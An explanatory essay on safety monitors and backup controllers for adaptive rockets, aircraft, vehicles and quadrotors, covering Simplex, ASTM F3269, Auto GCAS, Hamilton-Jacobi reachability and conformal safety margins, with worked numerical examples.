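Leaving out this friction was a real modelling error. *Flight Performance and Stability of Space Launch System Core Stage* (Wall, Russell and colleagues, 2023) recounts that engineers had long omitted it from their flight control models because it seemed negligible on the Space Shuttle. A test firing on the ground showed that it was not negligible. Calculations with pessimistic values then predicted that the engines might swing back and forth by about 0.1 degrees every five to ten seconds. The engineers judged this harmless and accepted it for the first flight. The flight data contain small oscillations with a similar period, though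 they are less regular than the simulated ones. The problem was discovered through a full-scale ground test, of a kind the Conestoga never had, and the adaptive gain played no part in the discovery.

Artemis II launched on 1 April 2026 with four astronauts. NASA (2026) reported in its first assessment that the rocket had performed well and put the spacecraft accurately where it needed to be, but gave no figures for the adaptive gain. Comparing such figures with those from Artemis I in 2022 would need some care, because NASA (2025) had planned to drop the boosters four seconds earlier, which shortens the phase in which the gain had moved most. Engineers had also added strakes, narrow fins beside the booster attachments, because unsteady airflow had caused more vibration there than expected.

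A flight on which k stays near 1 is strong evidence that the adaptive part does no harm in ordinary conditions, but almost no evidence that it can rescue a failing flight, since a rocket with k fixed at 1 would have flown nearly the same path. More successful launches will add evidence of rescue only slowly. If one launch in fifty met a modelling error serious enough to need the adaptive gain, two launches would have a 96 per cent chance of meeting none. The evidence for rescue still comes from the simulations and the F/A-18 tests, where engineers chose the failures.

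### What a single number cannot do

Orr and VanZwieten wanted a controller that would handle failures nobody could "even imagine". Their best argument for the design is its simplicity, because engineers know what a stronger or weaker command does to a rocket and can check both extremes before launch. The F-15's engineers could not check every combination of their networks' weights in the same way.

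Some problems have no solution within the gain's permitted range. Suppose a rocket is more aerodynamically unstable and more flexible than expected. It needs a higher gain for the first problem and a lower one for the second. If Ke·ye and Ks·ys both equal 0.8, they cancel, k stays at 1, and the adaptation corrects neither problem.

The rule also has no lasting memory, because the third term always pulls k back towards 1. The gain can therefore stay above 1 only while some tracking error remains. In one of the 2017 simulations, with the fixed gains set too low, adaptation held the rocket in a small, steady oscillation instead of removing the motion. A controller that retained the gain it learned could do better if that gain were correct, but it would also retain an incorrect gain.

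The adaptive gain also cannot correct an unwanted link between two axes, because k can only make the command in each axis stronger or weaker. The F-15's networks could at least apply a correction intended to cancel the roll that a jammed stabilator added to each pitch command.

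## Switching to a backup controller under Simplex and ASTM F3269

When the F-15's limiter detected a faulty command, it switched off the neural networks and returned the aircraft to its conventional control laws. Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, is the general form of this arrangement. It combines an untrusted main controller that performs well, a simpler backup controller that engineers trust, and a switch that selects between them. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) explain in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that Simplex was originally meant to let engineers upgrade control software safely while the system was running.

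Like the factory robot's monitor, Simplex suits adaptive controllers because nobody has to predict what the main controller will learn. However, the backup can help only if it takes over while recovery is still possible.

### The last moment to brake

Suppose a delivery vehicle is driving at 10 m/s towards an obstacle. Its main controller learns from experience, and its backup does nothing but brake, slowing the vehicle by 5 m/s every second. A delay of 0.2 seconds passes between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes take hold. The vehicle therefore needs

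10 × 0.2 + 10² / (2 × 5) = 2 + 10 = 12 metres

to stop. If the monitor waits until the obstacle is 11 metres away, the vehicle hits it at about 3 m/s, however reliable the backup is. At 20 m/s the stopping distance rises to 44 metres, so a fixed trigger distance would be wrong at most speeds.

As with the factory robot, the margin also has to allow for acceleration during the delay. If the main controller could accelerate at 3 m/s² in those 0.2 seconds, the vehicle would need 13.3 metres.

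The safe set here contains every combination of distance d and speed v for which

d ≥ 0.2v + v²/10

Once the brakes are on, the first term drops out. From any state in this set, braking keeps the vehicle clear of the obstacle.

Hobbs and colleagues describe how a switch can use such a set. In each control cycle, the monitor predicts where the main controller's next command would take the vehicle. If the predicted state is in the safe set, the vehicle carries out the command. If not, the backup takes over immediately, while the current state is still safe. A vehicle that starts in the safe set therefore never leaves it, provided the predictions are right.

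Few machines have a safe set that can be written as a one-line formula. For an aircraft near mountains, the monitor can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the predicted state. The simulated path must avoid every hazard and end somewhere the aircraft can remain, such as a loiter circle. This requires less mathematical analysis before the flight, and engineers can account for a change in the aircraft by updating the simulation. However, prediction errors grow with the length of the simulated path.

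### Handing control back

Returning control to the main controller needs its own rule. Suppose the brakes take hold after 0.05 seconds rather than the worst-case 0.2 seconds. After half a second of braking, the vehicle is back in the safe set, 7.1 metres from the obstacle and moving at 7.5 m/s. If the switch now returns control to the main controller, which would still accelerate, the monitor has to trigger braking again almost at once.

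Engineers call this rapid switching chatter. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it can wear out actuators, interrupt other components and make passengers uncomfortable. Designers usually prevent it by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it away. For example, the main controller might regain control only when the vehicle is 3 metres further from the obstacle than its stopping distance requires. The vehicle would then brake to a standstill if the obstacle was stationary, but the main controller would regain control if the obstacle moved away. Other systems keep the backup in control until a person resets them.

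Frequent switching can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable by itself. This can happen because each controller reduces its own measure of how far the system is from its target, but may let the other's measure grow. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) design sets of backup controllers that run at different rates, and permit only switches that preserve a required speed of recovery. They also give the backup a deadline for recovery, because many existing designs guarantee only that the system will recover eventually.

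Designers also have to stop or correct an adaptive controller's learning while the backup is braking, much as the F-15's limiter froze the networks when it clipped their commands.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published its standard for such systems in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), calls the main controller a "complex function". The term covers anything that has not gone through accepted aerospace design assurance, the documented process by which developers show that software and hardware meet their requirements. A complex function could be a neural network, a car component whose source code is unavailable, or a human pilot.

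The standard divides the system into five parts:

| Part | Task | Needs design assurance? |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Controls the aircraft in normal operation | No |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data before the other assured parts use them | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects who is in control | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on the output of exactly one controller | Yes |
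| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft within its bounds | Yes |

A safety assessment of the aircraft determines how much assurance the four trusted parts need. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision of the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that these parts must meet the level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a faulty autopilot could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, switch and backup need the strictest level. The assurance work therefore moves to parts that are simpler and easier to verify, without lowering the standard.

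Designers must set two limits, one inside the other. The outer limit is the edge of acceptable behaviour, and crossing it means the whole arrangement has failed. The inner limit is the threshold at which the backup takes over. For the delivery vehicle at 10 m/s, the outer limit is the obstacle itself and the inner limit is 12 metres before it. To place the inner limit, designers must quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. The standard gives no numerical limits and prescribes no particular hazard analysis, so the quality of the limits depends on the designer's safety assessment.

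The designer must also work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which it can protect the aircraft. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the conditions in which each backup works, and M₁, M₂ and so on are those in which each monitor works, then

coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …)

Each condition covered must have at least one backup and at least one monitor that work in it. Suppose a drone flies at up to 120 metres, its monitor works at any height, and its only backup is a parachute that needs 40 metres to open. Coverage runs from 40 to 120 metres. The designer has to add a second backup for lower heights, such as an automatic landing, or keep the drone above 40 metres.

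ASTM F3269 only recommends that designers achieve an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent frequent switching, although these are among the problems that matter most in practice. It sets no figure for either. It does require designers to prevent harmful jolts during a switch, and to detect and handle failures in the trusted parts.

When several monitors disagree, the system needs a rule for choosing between them. Hobbs and colleagues describe a NASA design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. If a drone is about to hit the ground and cross a forbidden boundary, the drone avoids the ground first and may cross the boundary. A single integrated system could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would cost more and take longer to develop.

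The 2017 edition covered the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition still focuses mainly on unmanned aircraft, but it applies to aircraft systems more generally and allows for use on piloted aircraft. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the revision also added designs with several monitors and more worked examples, and was meant to state requirements as results so that designers could choose their own methods. Hobbs and colleagues add that it allowed for designs that modify commands instead of switching controllers. The 2021 edition also allows upgrades to the complex function after certification with minimal changes to the approval. ASTM lists it as the active version.

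Two of the worked examples involve controllers that learn in flight. One is an autopilot with an automatic backup and the pilot as a second backup. The other is an experimental aircraft whose neural network learns how the real aircraft differs from its design model, with a safety pilot ready to take over. Nagarajan and colleagues say that flight tests of autonomous vehicles commonly rely on a safety pilot. Relying on one is reasonable for a test flight with an alert specialist watching, but harder to justify for a drone far out of sight.

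### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The standard's first example is a ground collision avoidance system, such as the Auto GCAS fielded on the F-16. The complex function in this example is the pilot, who, though licensed, may become disoriented or lose consciousness.

Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. It compares this path with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. If the path would touch the buffered terrain, the system begins the recovery, with a 5 g pull-up, and returns control once the aircraft is clear. The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre, so engineers could verify it in advance, and pilots recognise it from their training.

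The US Air Force began using Auto GCAS on F-16s in the autumn of 2014. In the 2016 incident, when a student pilot lost consciousness, the instructor radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up when it was less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This is strong evidence that the switching principle works, because the main controller, the pilot, could not respond.

Hobbs and colleagues list conditions in which the system must not intervene, including landing, aerial refuelling, very low speed and the failure of a subsystem it depends on. Pilots can also turn it off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. These exceptions prevent dangerous or annoying interventions, but they also mean the system does not protect against some possible crashes.

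Its use is still spreading. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy plans to fit the system to two more types of aircraft, the Super Hornet and the Growler. Israel will install it on its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). In Taiwan, where an F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, the system was still being tested that October, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). These decisions show that air forces want the system, but not how often it misses a danger or intervenes needlessly.

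Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a monitor for a damaged aircraft would. The terrain is fixed and mapped, and engineers know how well a healthy F-16 can pull up. If damage limited the aircraft to 3 g, a prediction based on 5 g would start the recovery too late.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A switch leaves the main controller alone until the last moment and then replaces it entirely. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that adjust each command just enough to keep the system safe. For the delivery vehicle, ignoring the delay, let

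h = d − v²/10

be the distance left over after a full stop. At h = 0, only full braking will do. The filter limits how fast this spare distance may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −kh

The constant k sets how early the filter begins to act. With k equal to 1 per second, the rule works out as a limit on acceleration, u ≤ 5(h/v − 1). At 10 m/s it gives:

| Distance to obstacle | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
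| 30 m | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 0 (no speeding up) |
| 15 m | −2.5 m/s² (moderate braking) |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the main controller's command is within the limit, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted command. The vehicle slows smoothly, and there is no switching between controllers that could cause chatter.

The drawback is that the filter intervenes earlier. It is already braking at 15 metres, whereas a switch without delay could wait until 10. The filter must also solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle, which requires a model of how each command affects h. If no permitted command exists, for example because someone steps into the road, the filter has no command to issue, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for that case.

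### Overly cautious boundaries

Engineers can rarely calculate a safe set exactly, so they use a smaller one that they can prove is safe. Suppose they assume braking of only 2.5 m/s² to allow for wet roads. The trigger distance at 10 m/s becomes 22 metres, and on a dry road the backup takes control 10 metres too early every time. Even an excellent main controller would spend much of its time disconnected.

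Maderbacher and colleagues address caution caused by the proof method. Programs that verify a controller usually enclose its possible paths in simple shapes that are somewhat too large, and the excess accumulates, so the region they prove safe is smaller than the true safe set. Their system starts with such a region and enlarges it during operation. When the main controller's command would lead outside the region, the backup takes over. The system then tries to prove that the backup would also have been safe from the state the command would have led to. If it succeeds, it adds that state, and all those the backup would reach from it, to the region, and allows the same command next time.

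If the proof fails, the program tries to repair the backup by finding a short sequence of commands that leads back into the proven region. This makes the backup adaptive too, but each change has its own proof. The proofs still depend on the model of the machine. If the model uses a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² and the real brakes have worn, the program can add unsafe states to the proven region.

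Hobbs and colleagues describe another design in which a monitor checks each escape path before relying on it, so a proven backup isn't required. For example, an unverified planner might propose steering the delivery vehicle onto the hard shoulder. The monitor simulates the path and stores it if it is safe. If the planner finds nothing acceptable in the next cycle, the vehicle follows the stored path. This lets designers use a sophisticated backup, even a neural network, but the safety of a stored path depends on the accuracy of the forecast used to check it. If another car pulls onto the shoulder, the vehicle may have no valid plan left.

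### Retraining after an intervention

In ordinary Simplex, an intervention does not improve the main controller, which may repeat the same bad command as soon as it regains control. Neural Simplex, a design by Dung Phan and colleagues, retrains the main neural network while the backup is in control so that the network avoids the kind of command that caused the switch. It then returns control to the network. If the retraining works, interventions become rarer and the vehicle performs better.

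In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea, though their controllers learned in simulation before any use in service. Each controller learned what command to give and how long to wait before the next one. A backup overrode unsafe choices, and the training program deducted 100 points for every override. On two balancing tasks and a simulated drone, the controllers learned to wait longer between commands than a conventional method did. Removing the backup shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. But when the reward for waiting was very high, some controllers exceeded the safe limit and triggered the backup continually.

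A penalty for interventions can also lead the main controller to operate just inside the monitor's threshold. This is efficient if the threshold is right, but if it is slightly wrong, a retrained controller may be more likely to expose the error than one that usually operates further from the threshold.

### Changing the main controller without a new safety case

The main promise of Simplex, as Hobbs and colleagues state explicitly, is that engineers can change the main controller without repeating the safety argument. Neural Simplex relies on this. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes Simplex as the run-time layer for vehicles and drones that use large AI models, with a verified controller that takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour.

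Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove when the promise holds. It is attractive for learned controllers, they explain, because developers update these too often to certify the whole system again each time. They begin with a common design that breaks the promise. Suppose a monitor tests each proposed command separately and wrongly accepts an unsafe one 5 per cent of the time. If a controller proposes one command per cycle, the risk is 5 per cent. But many learned planners try again after a rejection. If all the proposals are unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor accepts at least one of ten is

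1 − (1 − 0.05)¹⁰ = 0.40

With 50 attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is 0.92. This happens without any deception, because the planner keeps proposing commands until the monitor accepts one. Replacing a controller that makes one proposal with one that makes 50 would therefore invalidate the safety case, even though the monitor had not changed.

To fix this, the monitor should compute the whole set of permitted commands and control the probability that the set contains any unsafe one. Further attempts then add no risk, because that probability already covers every command in the set. Wan and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient to limit the probability of accepting an unsafe command, whatever the main controller does. To extend the guarantee to the behaviour of the whole system, they also require that the main controller can reach the actuators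 only through the monitor and that engineers have certified the backup in advance.

Under these conditions, the probability of a safety violation during a mission is at most

Γ + Σε + η

Here Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the monitor's estimated set of possible states. Each ε is the chance of an error in one cycle's calculation of the permitted set, and η is the risk that remains after the backup is certified. If the calculation is deterministic, every ε is zero. Basic Simplex is the special case in which the monitor knows the state exactly, so only η remains. None of the three terms depends on the main controller, which may learn, change during the mission or even be malicious.

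#### When the monitor cannot see enough

A monitor with limited sensors faces a trade-off that no design can remove. Suppose the road may be icy, which reduces braking to 2 m/s². At 10 m/s the vehicle then needs 27 metres to stop instead of 12. When it is 27 metres from the obstacle, it can safely continue for a moment on a dry road, but on ice it has to brake now. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

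where α is the chance of wrongly letting the vehicle continue on ice, β is the chance of needlessly stopping it from continuing on a dry road, and δ measures how well the sensors can distinguish the two surfaces, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is 0.1 and the designer wants needless interventions only 5 per cent of the time, the monitor will let the vehicle continue on ice at least 85 per cent of the time.

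Better information raises δ. For instance, a brief touch of the brakes might reveal a slippery surface. Otherwise the designer can keep the vehicle off the road in freezing weather, permit only commands that are safe on both surfaces, or hand control to the backup when no such command exists. All of these reduce performance somewhat, but none relies on a guess about the surface.

#### What a new controller can still change

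The theorem is strong, but its conditions are hard to meet. The monitor's error estimate must hold whatever the main controller does. For example, if engineers measured a distance sensor's accuracy while the old controller was driving gently, a new controller that corners hard may tilt the sensor and make it less accurate, so the old figure for Γ would no longer apply. Designers must also avoid shortcuts such as relaxing a check when the main controller reports high confidence, because that would let the untrusted controller bypass the monitor.

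The backup's certification must also hold for any main controller, including one that triggers the backup constantly. In practice, engineers might know only the backup's failure rate per takeover, and the safety case would then depend on how often the main controller triggers it. Suppose the backup fails once in 10,000 takeovers. If the main controller triggers it once every 100 hours, it fails once per million hours. If an upgraded controller triggers it every hour, it fails once per 10,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

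ASTM's advice fits this more cautious reading. Its standard is meant to reduce changes to an approval after an upgrade, but ASTM does not promise to eliminate them. It also warns designers against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor main controller. An operator would at least need to check after each upgrade that the monitor's inputs are still valid and that interventions are not much more frequent. Whether regulators will accept a controller that keeps changing in service is a separate legal question.

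### Faults shared by the controller and its monitor

A backup offers little protection against a fault that affects the whole system. Suppose the delivery vehicle has one distance sensor, which overstates distances by 3 metres. The monitor brakes when the sensor reads 12 metres, but the obstacle is only 9 metres away. The vehicle hits it at about 5.5 m/s, even though the main controller, monitor and backup may all be working as designed.

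The input manager in ASTM's standard is meant to catch bad data by checking that values are possible, such as a compass heading between 0 and 360 degrees, and that they agree with other measurements. A constant error can pass some of these checks. The faulty distance reading is plausible, and at 10 m/s it still falls by 10 metres each second, which matches the speed from the wheel sensors. A second, independent distance sensor would reveal the error. The standard allows monitors to use different methods and inputs but does not require them to.

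On the F-16, a failed navigation unit could in principle make Auto GCAS roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that hardware and software tests guard against such failures, and the system must not intervene when it detects a failure. Staying inactive prevents a dangerous manoeuvre but leaves the pilot without protection.

Shared computers create a similar risk. If the main controller overloads a processor that also runs the monitor, the delay before braking might grow from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds, and the vehicle would then need 15 metres to stop instead of 12. ASTM recommends separating the parts of the system, which would help prevent this.

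Wear and damage are a particular problem when the main controller is adaptive, because the trusted monitor and backup can end up using less accurate information about the vehicle than the untrusted main controller. If the vehicle's brakes weaken to 4 m/s², the main controller may learn to brake earlier. The monitor and backup still use 5 m/s², so a takeover at 12 metres ends in a collision at about 4.5 m/s. Correcting this requires recalculating the safe set from measurements made during operation, which researchers have tried with a quadrotor.

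## Recomputing a quadrotor's safe limits from flight data

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, 2017) recalculated the safe set of a small quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, from its flight data. A learning algorithm adjusted the quadrotor's controller to follow a changing target height in a room, and a supervisor could override the controller's commands. This extends the Simplex arrangement in two ways. The supervisor updates the boundary of the safe set from flight data, and between updates it checks whether the quadrotor is moving as the model predicts.

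The quadrotor had to stay between 0 and 2.8 metres to avoid hitting the floor or the ceiling. Flight data changed the estimate of how close it could fly to these limits and still recover, but not the limits themselves. An estimate fixed in advance would have had to be cautious, which leaves a learning algorithm little room to experiment.

### A game against the worst disturbance

A separate on-board controller kept the quadrotor level, so the safety calculation needed only two variables, height and vertical speed. The model of vertical acceleration was

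a = k·u + k₀ − 9.8 + d

where u is the thrust command, from 0 to 1. Fisac and colleagues found k and k₀ by standing the vehicle on a scale and recording how much lighter it became as the thrust rose. The last term, d, is the disturbance, which stands for every force the model leaves out.

They found the safe set using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game between two players. One chooses the thrust and tries to keep the quadrotor away from the floor and ceiling. The other chooses the disturbance, within an allowed range, and tries to cause a collision. The value of a state, V, is the closest the quadrotor will come to the floor or ceiling if it starts in that state and both players play optimally. If V is positive, the quadrotor can avoid a collision under any sequence of disturbances within that range, not only the worst.

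As an example, take a quadrotor that is falling at 2 m/s and can accelerate upwards at 5 m/s² on full thrust. If the disturbance can be anything up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction, the worst case leaves 3.5 m/s² for stopping the fall, which takes

2² / (2 × 3.5) = 0.57 metres

From a height of 1 metre, the quadrotor gets no closer than 0.43 metres to the floor, so V is 0.43. From 0.5 metres, V is negative and a collision is possible.

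For the real vehicle, a computer calculates V at every point on a grid of heights and speeds. It starts with each point's distance from the floor or ceiling, then works backwards in time, lowering the value wherever the opponent could force a closer approach. When the values stop changing, the computer stores them in a table along with the safest thrust for each state. In flight, the learning algorithm has control while V is positive, and the supervisor applies the safest thrust when V reaches zero.

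### Estimating the disturbance from flight data

The size of the safe set depends on the width of the allowed range, which flight data can narrow. At each moment, the computer subtracts the model's predicted acceleration from the measured acceleration. The difference is a noisy measurement of d at that height and speed.

A Gaussian process turns these scattered measurements into an estimate for every state. It assumes that similar states have similar disturbances, and it produces both a best estimate m and a standard deviation s, which is small near the data and large far from them. The new range for the disturbance is

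m − z·s to m + z·s

Fisac and colleagues used z = 1.96, which should give a range that contains the true disturbance at any given state with 95 per cent probability. The computer then solves the game again with this range and replaces the old table.

Suppose that, at low heights, the data give a best estimate of −0.3 m/s² (a slight downward push) with a standard deviation of 0.2. The range then runs from −0.69 to 0.09 m/s². The worst downward push is now 0.69 m/s² instead of 1.5, so a quadrotor falling at 2 m/s needs 0.46 metres to stop, and falling at that speed at a height of 0.5 metres is now inside the safe set.

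The safe set can also shrink. If the best estimate were −1.5 with the same standard deviation, the worst push would be 1.89 and the stopping distance 0.64 metres. A fall from 0.6 metres, which the original range allowed, would then be outside the safe set.

### Checking the model between updates

Solving the game again can take seconds or minutes, and a quadrotor can hit the floor in less than one. Fisac and colleagues therefore added a second monitor that uses each new measurement immediately. It calculates the probability, given all the data so far, that the disturbance at the current state lies within the range used for the present safe set. They write this probability as λ. The learning algorithm keeps control only if

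V > 0 and λ > λ₀

where λ₀ is a threshold that the designer chooses. If either condition fails, the supervisor applies the safest thrust.

Just after a new safe set comes into use, λ is 95 per cent everywhere. Suppose new measurements then move the best estimate in the example from −0.3 to −0.6, while the standard deviation stays at 0.2. Much of the probability now lies below −0.69, the lower end of the range, so λ falls to about 68 per cent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the supervisor would step in, even if the state's value in the table were still well above zero.

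Fisac and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why early intervention helps. States with equal value V form contours. If the disturbance range is correct all along any one contour between the vehicle's current value and zero, the safest thrust can keep the vehicle inside that contour, even if the model is wrong everywhere beyond it. A supervisor that waits until V reaches zero can rely only on the zero contour.

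Ideally, the monitor would calculate the probability that such a contour exists. That requires checking many states at once, but the numerical methods available to Fisac and colleagues could handle only about 25. They used λ instead, which covers only the current state. It guarantees, with probability λ, that the safest thrust will keep V from falling at that moment, but not that the vehicle will stay safe for the rest of the flight.

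### Three flight experiments

Motion-capture cameras measured the quadrotor's position in all three experiments, and a laptop ran the learning algorithm and the supervisor.

The first experiment tested only the basic override, with a fixed disturbance range of ±1.5 m/s², and the quadrotor never crashed. Fisac and colleagues set every adjustable weight of the learning controller to zero and started it in mid-air. It gave no useful thrust, so the quadrotor fell. At the edge of the safe set, the supervisor commanded full thrust and brought the quadrotor to a hover just above the floor. The two controllers then alternated rapidly. After about 40 seconds, the learning controller lifted the quadrotor towards its target height, which switched between 1.5 metres and 0.1 metres. By 60 seconds it was roughly following the target, and the supervisor intervened only during steep descents.

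The overrides also slowed the learning. The algorithm learned from the results of its own commands, and while the supervisor was flying, the measurements contained no information about those commands.

In the second experiment, the quadrotor began with hand-tuned weights and the same cautious range, but the computer could now update the safe set. It began recalculating the set after 10 seconds of flight and took about 2 seconds. The new set was too large because the Gaussian process had very little data. The quadrotor soon measured disturbances near the edge of the new range, λ fell, and the supervisor repeatedly kept the vehicle away from the floor. An update based on 20 seconds of data produced a safe set between the first two in size. The learning controller then resumed low flight, and λ caused no more interventions.

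This is the most informative of the three results because the method itself caused the error. Updating the limits temporarily made them worse, and only the second monitor kept the quadrotor from relying on them.

The third experiment introduced a disturbance that the designers had not modelled. A lighter quadrotor, which wind affected more, followed a slow wave up and down. After about 45 seconds, the experimenters switched on a fan on the floor that blew sideways and slightly upwards. The quadrotor used extra control effort to stay level, which also changed its vertical motion, and the effect grew stronger near the floor. Without the second monitor, the quadrotor hit the floor several times. With it, λ dropped as the quadrotor descended into the airflow, and the supervisor kept the vehicle higher for the rest of the flight. Fisac and colleagues had fixed the disturbance range at ±2 m/s²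 and turned off updates to the safe set, so the improvement came from the second monitor alone.

The fan was a favourable case in two respects. Its effect increased gradually, so the quadrotor could measure a small discrepancy before it met a dangerous one. The quadrotor could also climb to where the model's predictions were reliable. When λ falls, the supervisor still takes its safest thrust from the old table, which is based on the model that has just become doubtful. For this fan, climbing was the right response, but a damaged rotor would make the model wrong at every height and leave the quadrotor no reliable region to retreat to.

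### Cost, confidence and rare disturbances

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points for each variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion. If the smaller grid took 2 seconds, the larger one would take more than six years at the same rate. Fisac and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes split a complicated machine into parts that hardly affect each other and analyse each one separately. Their experiments relied on such a split, with another controller handling sideways motion.

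The 95 per cent figure is the chance that the range is correct at a single state, not the chance of a flight without a collision. If a flight passed through 20 regions with independent errors, the chance that the range was correct in all of them would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The chance of staying safe could still be much higher, because a disturbance outside the range may push the quadrotor away from danger or occur where it has plenty of room. The 95 per cent figure alone cannot establish whether this outweighs the accumulation of errors across regions. The figure also depends on the Gaussian process's assumptions about how smoothly the disturbance varies, and ten seconds of data were not enough to make it reliable in the second experiment.

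Rare disturbances are the hardest problem. After a month of calm flights, the Gaussian process would have many measurements near zero, so it would narrow the range and enlarge the safe set. The quadrotor would then be allowed to fly faster near the floor when the first strong gust arrived. The theory also assumes that the disturbance is a fixed function of height and speed, and a gust that comes and goes violates this assumption. For slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as another variable, so that old measurements gradually count for less. This makes the estimate more current but gives no information about gusts that have never occurred. A designer could set a minimum width for the range, however calm the data, but this would make the safe set smaller.

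### Learned safe sets and conformal calibration

Later researchers replaced the grid with a neural network trained to output the value of any state, which makes larger problems practical. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes a network for a car model with eight variables. Its inputs also include the tyres' friction with the road, the strength of the disturbance and the shape of the nearby track boundary. When these conditions change, the car can look up the corresponding safe set without solving the game again. In tests near its handling limit, a full-sized vehicle stayed within the track's side boundaries in every session, even when the driving was deliberately adversarial. The 99th percentile of its acceleration was 0.99 g. However, the safeguard depends on accurate inputs, and if the friction value is too high, the car will look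 up a safe set meant for a drier road.

A trained network also makes errors that a fine grid would not. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore treats the network's safe set as only a candidate and corrects it with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a safety margin. In the simplest version, an engineer compares the network's predictions with trusted values for 99 test states and sorts the errors by size. The 95th smallest error becomes the margin. There is at least a 95 per cent chance that the next error will be no larger, provided it comes from the same conditions as the test states. If the margin is 0.12 metres, the supervisor intervenes when the predicted value falls to 0.12 metres instead of zero.

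The correction in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning* instead guarantees, with confidence of at least 1 − β, that a state drawn at random from the corrected safe set has a probability of at most ε of being unsafe. With β = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, an engineer can be 99 per cent confident that no more than one state in a thousand is wrongly included. But a vehicle does not visit states at random, and one that often operates near the set's boundary may encounter these unsafe states far more often than that.

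*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) combines conformal prediction with several trained networks instead of one. This should help when the networks make different errors, but they could all share a gap in their training data.

#### When conditions drift

Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026) state in *When Environments Shift* that conformal guarantees no longer hold when conditions in service stop resembling the test data. They observe a quantity that describes the change, such as traffic density, and use a trained generator to produce artificial data for its current value. The planner then calculates new margins from those data. They tested this method in a simulator under several kinds of change. It would not have helped with the fan unless someone had measured the airflow and included it when training the generator.

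Adaptive conformal inference needs no such measurement, because it adjusts the margin after each prediction. In a simple version, every miss widens the margin by 19 small steps and every correct prediction narrows it by one, so the margin settles near the target of one miss in 20. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses the method to decide when a supervisor should switch to the safe controller. If recent predictions of the safety values have been poor, the supervisor switches earlier, much as the second monitor did on the quadrotor.

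The method was also tried on a real robot arm, which had to stay on one side of an invisible wall. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds* compares several ways of allowing for the disturbance:

| Allowance for the disturbance | Result on the robot arm |
|---|---|
| None | Crossed the wall |
| Estimate without a margin | Smaller violations, but still crossed |
| Estimate with a fixed margin (90 or 100 per cent) | More cautious than the adaptive margin |
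| Estimate with an adaptive margin | Stayed on the safe side |

*Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) attributes most of the disturbance to errors in the model of the arm, which were far larger on the hardware than in simulation. Because these errors are always present, the margin can adapt to them before they do harm.

An adaptive margin widens only after a miss, so it reacts late to a sudden change. The method controls the long-run rate of misses, and a rate of one in 20 would allow 50 misses in a row during one gust if the other 950 predictions were correct. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) addresses a related weakness by adjusting the margin according to the severity of violations as well as their frequency. Overshooting a limit by half a metre then widens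 the margin more than overshooting it by a centimetre.

Wider margins restrict a vehicle more, sometimes unnecessarily. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) considers vehicles that must estimate during operation how a pedestrian will behave. It separates rare failures of that estimate from errors in the safety filter, which the standard method combines. In simulation, this made it possible to certify a substantially less restrictive filter.

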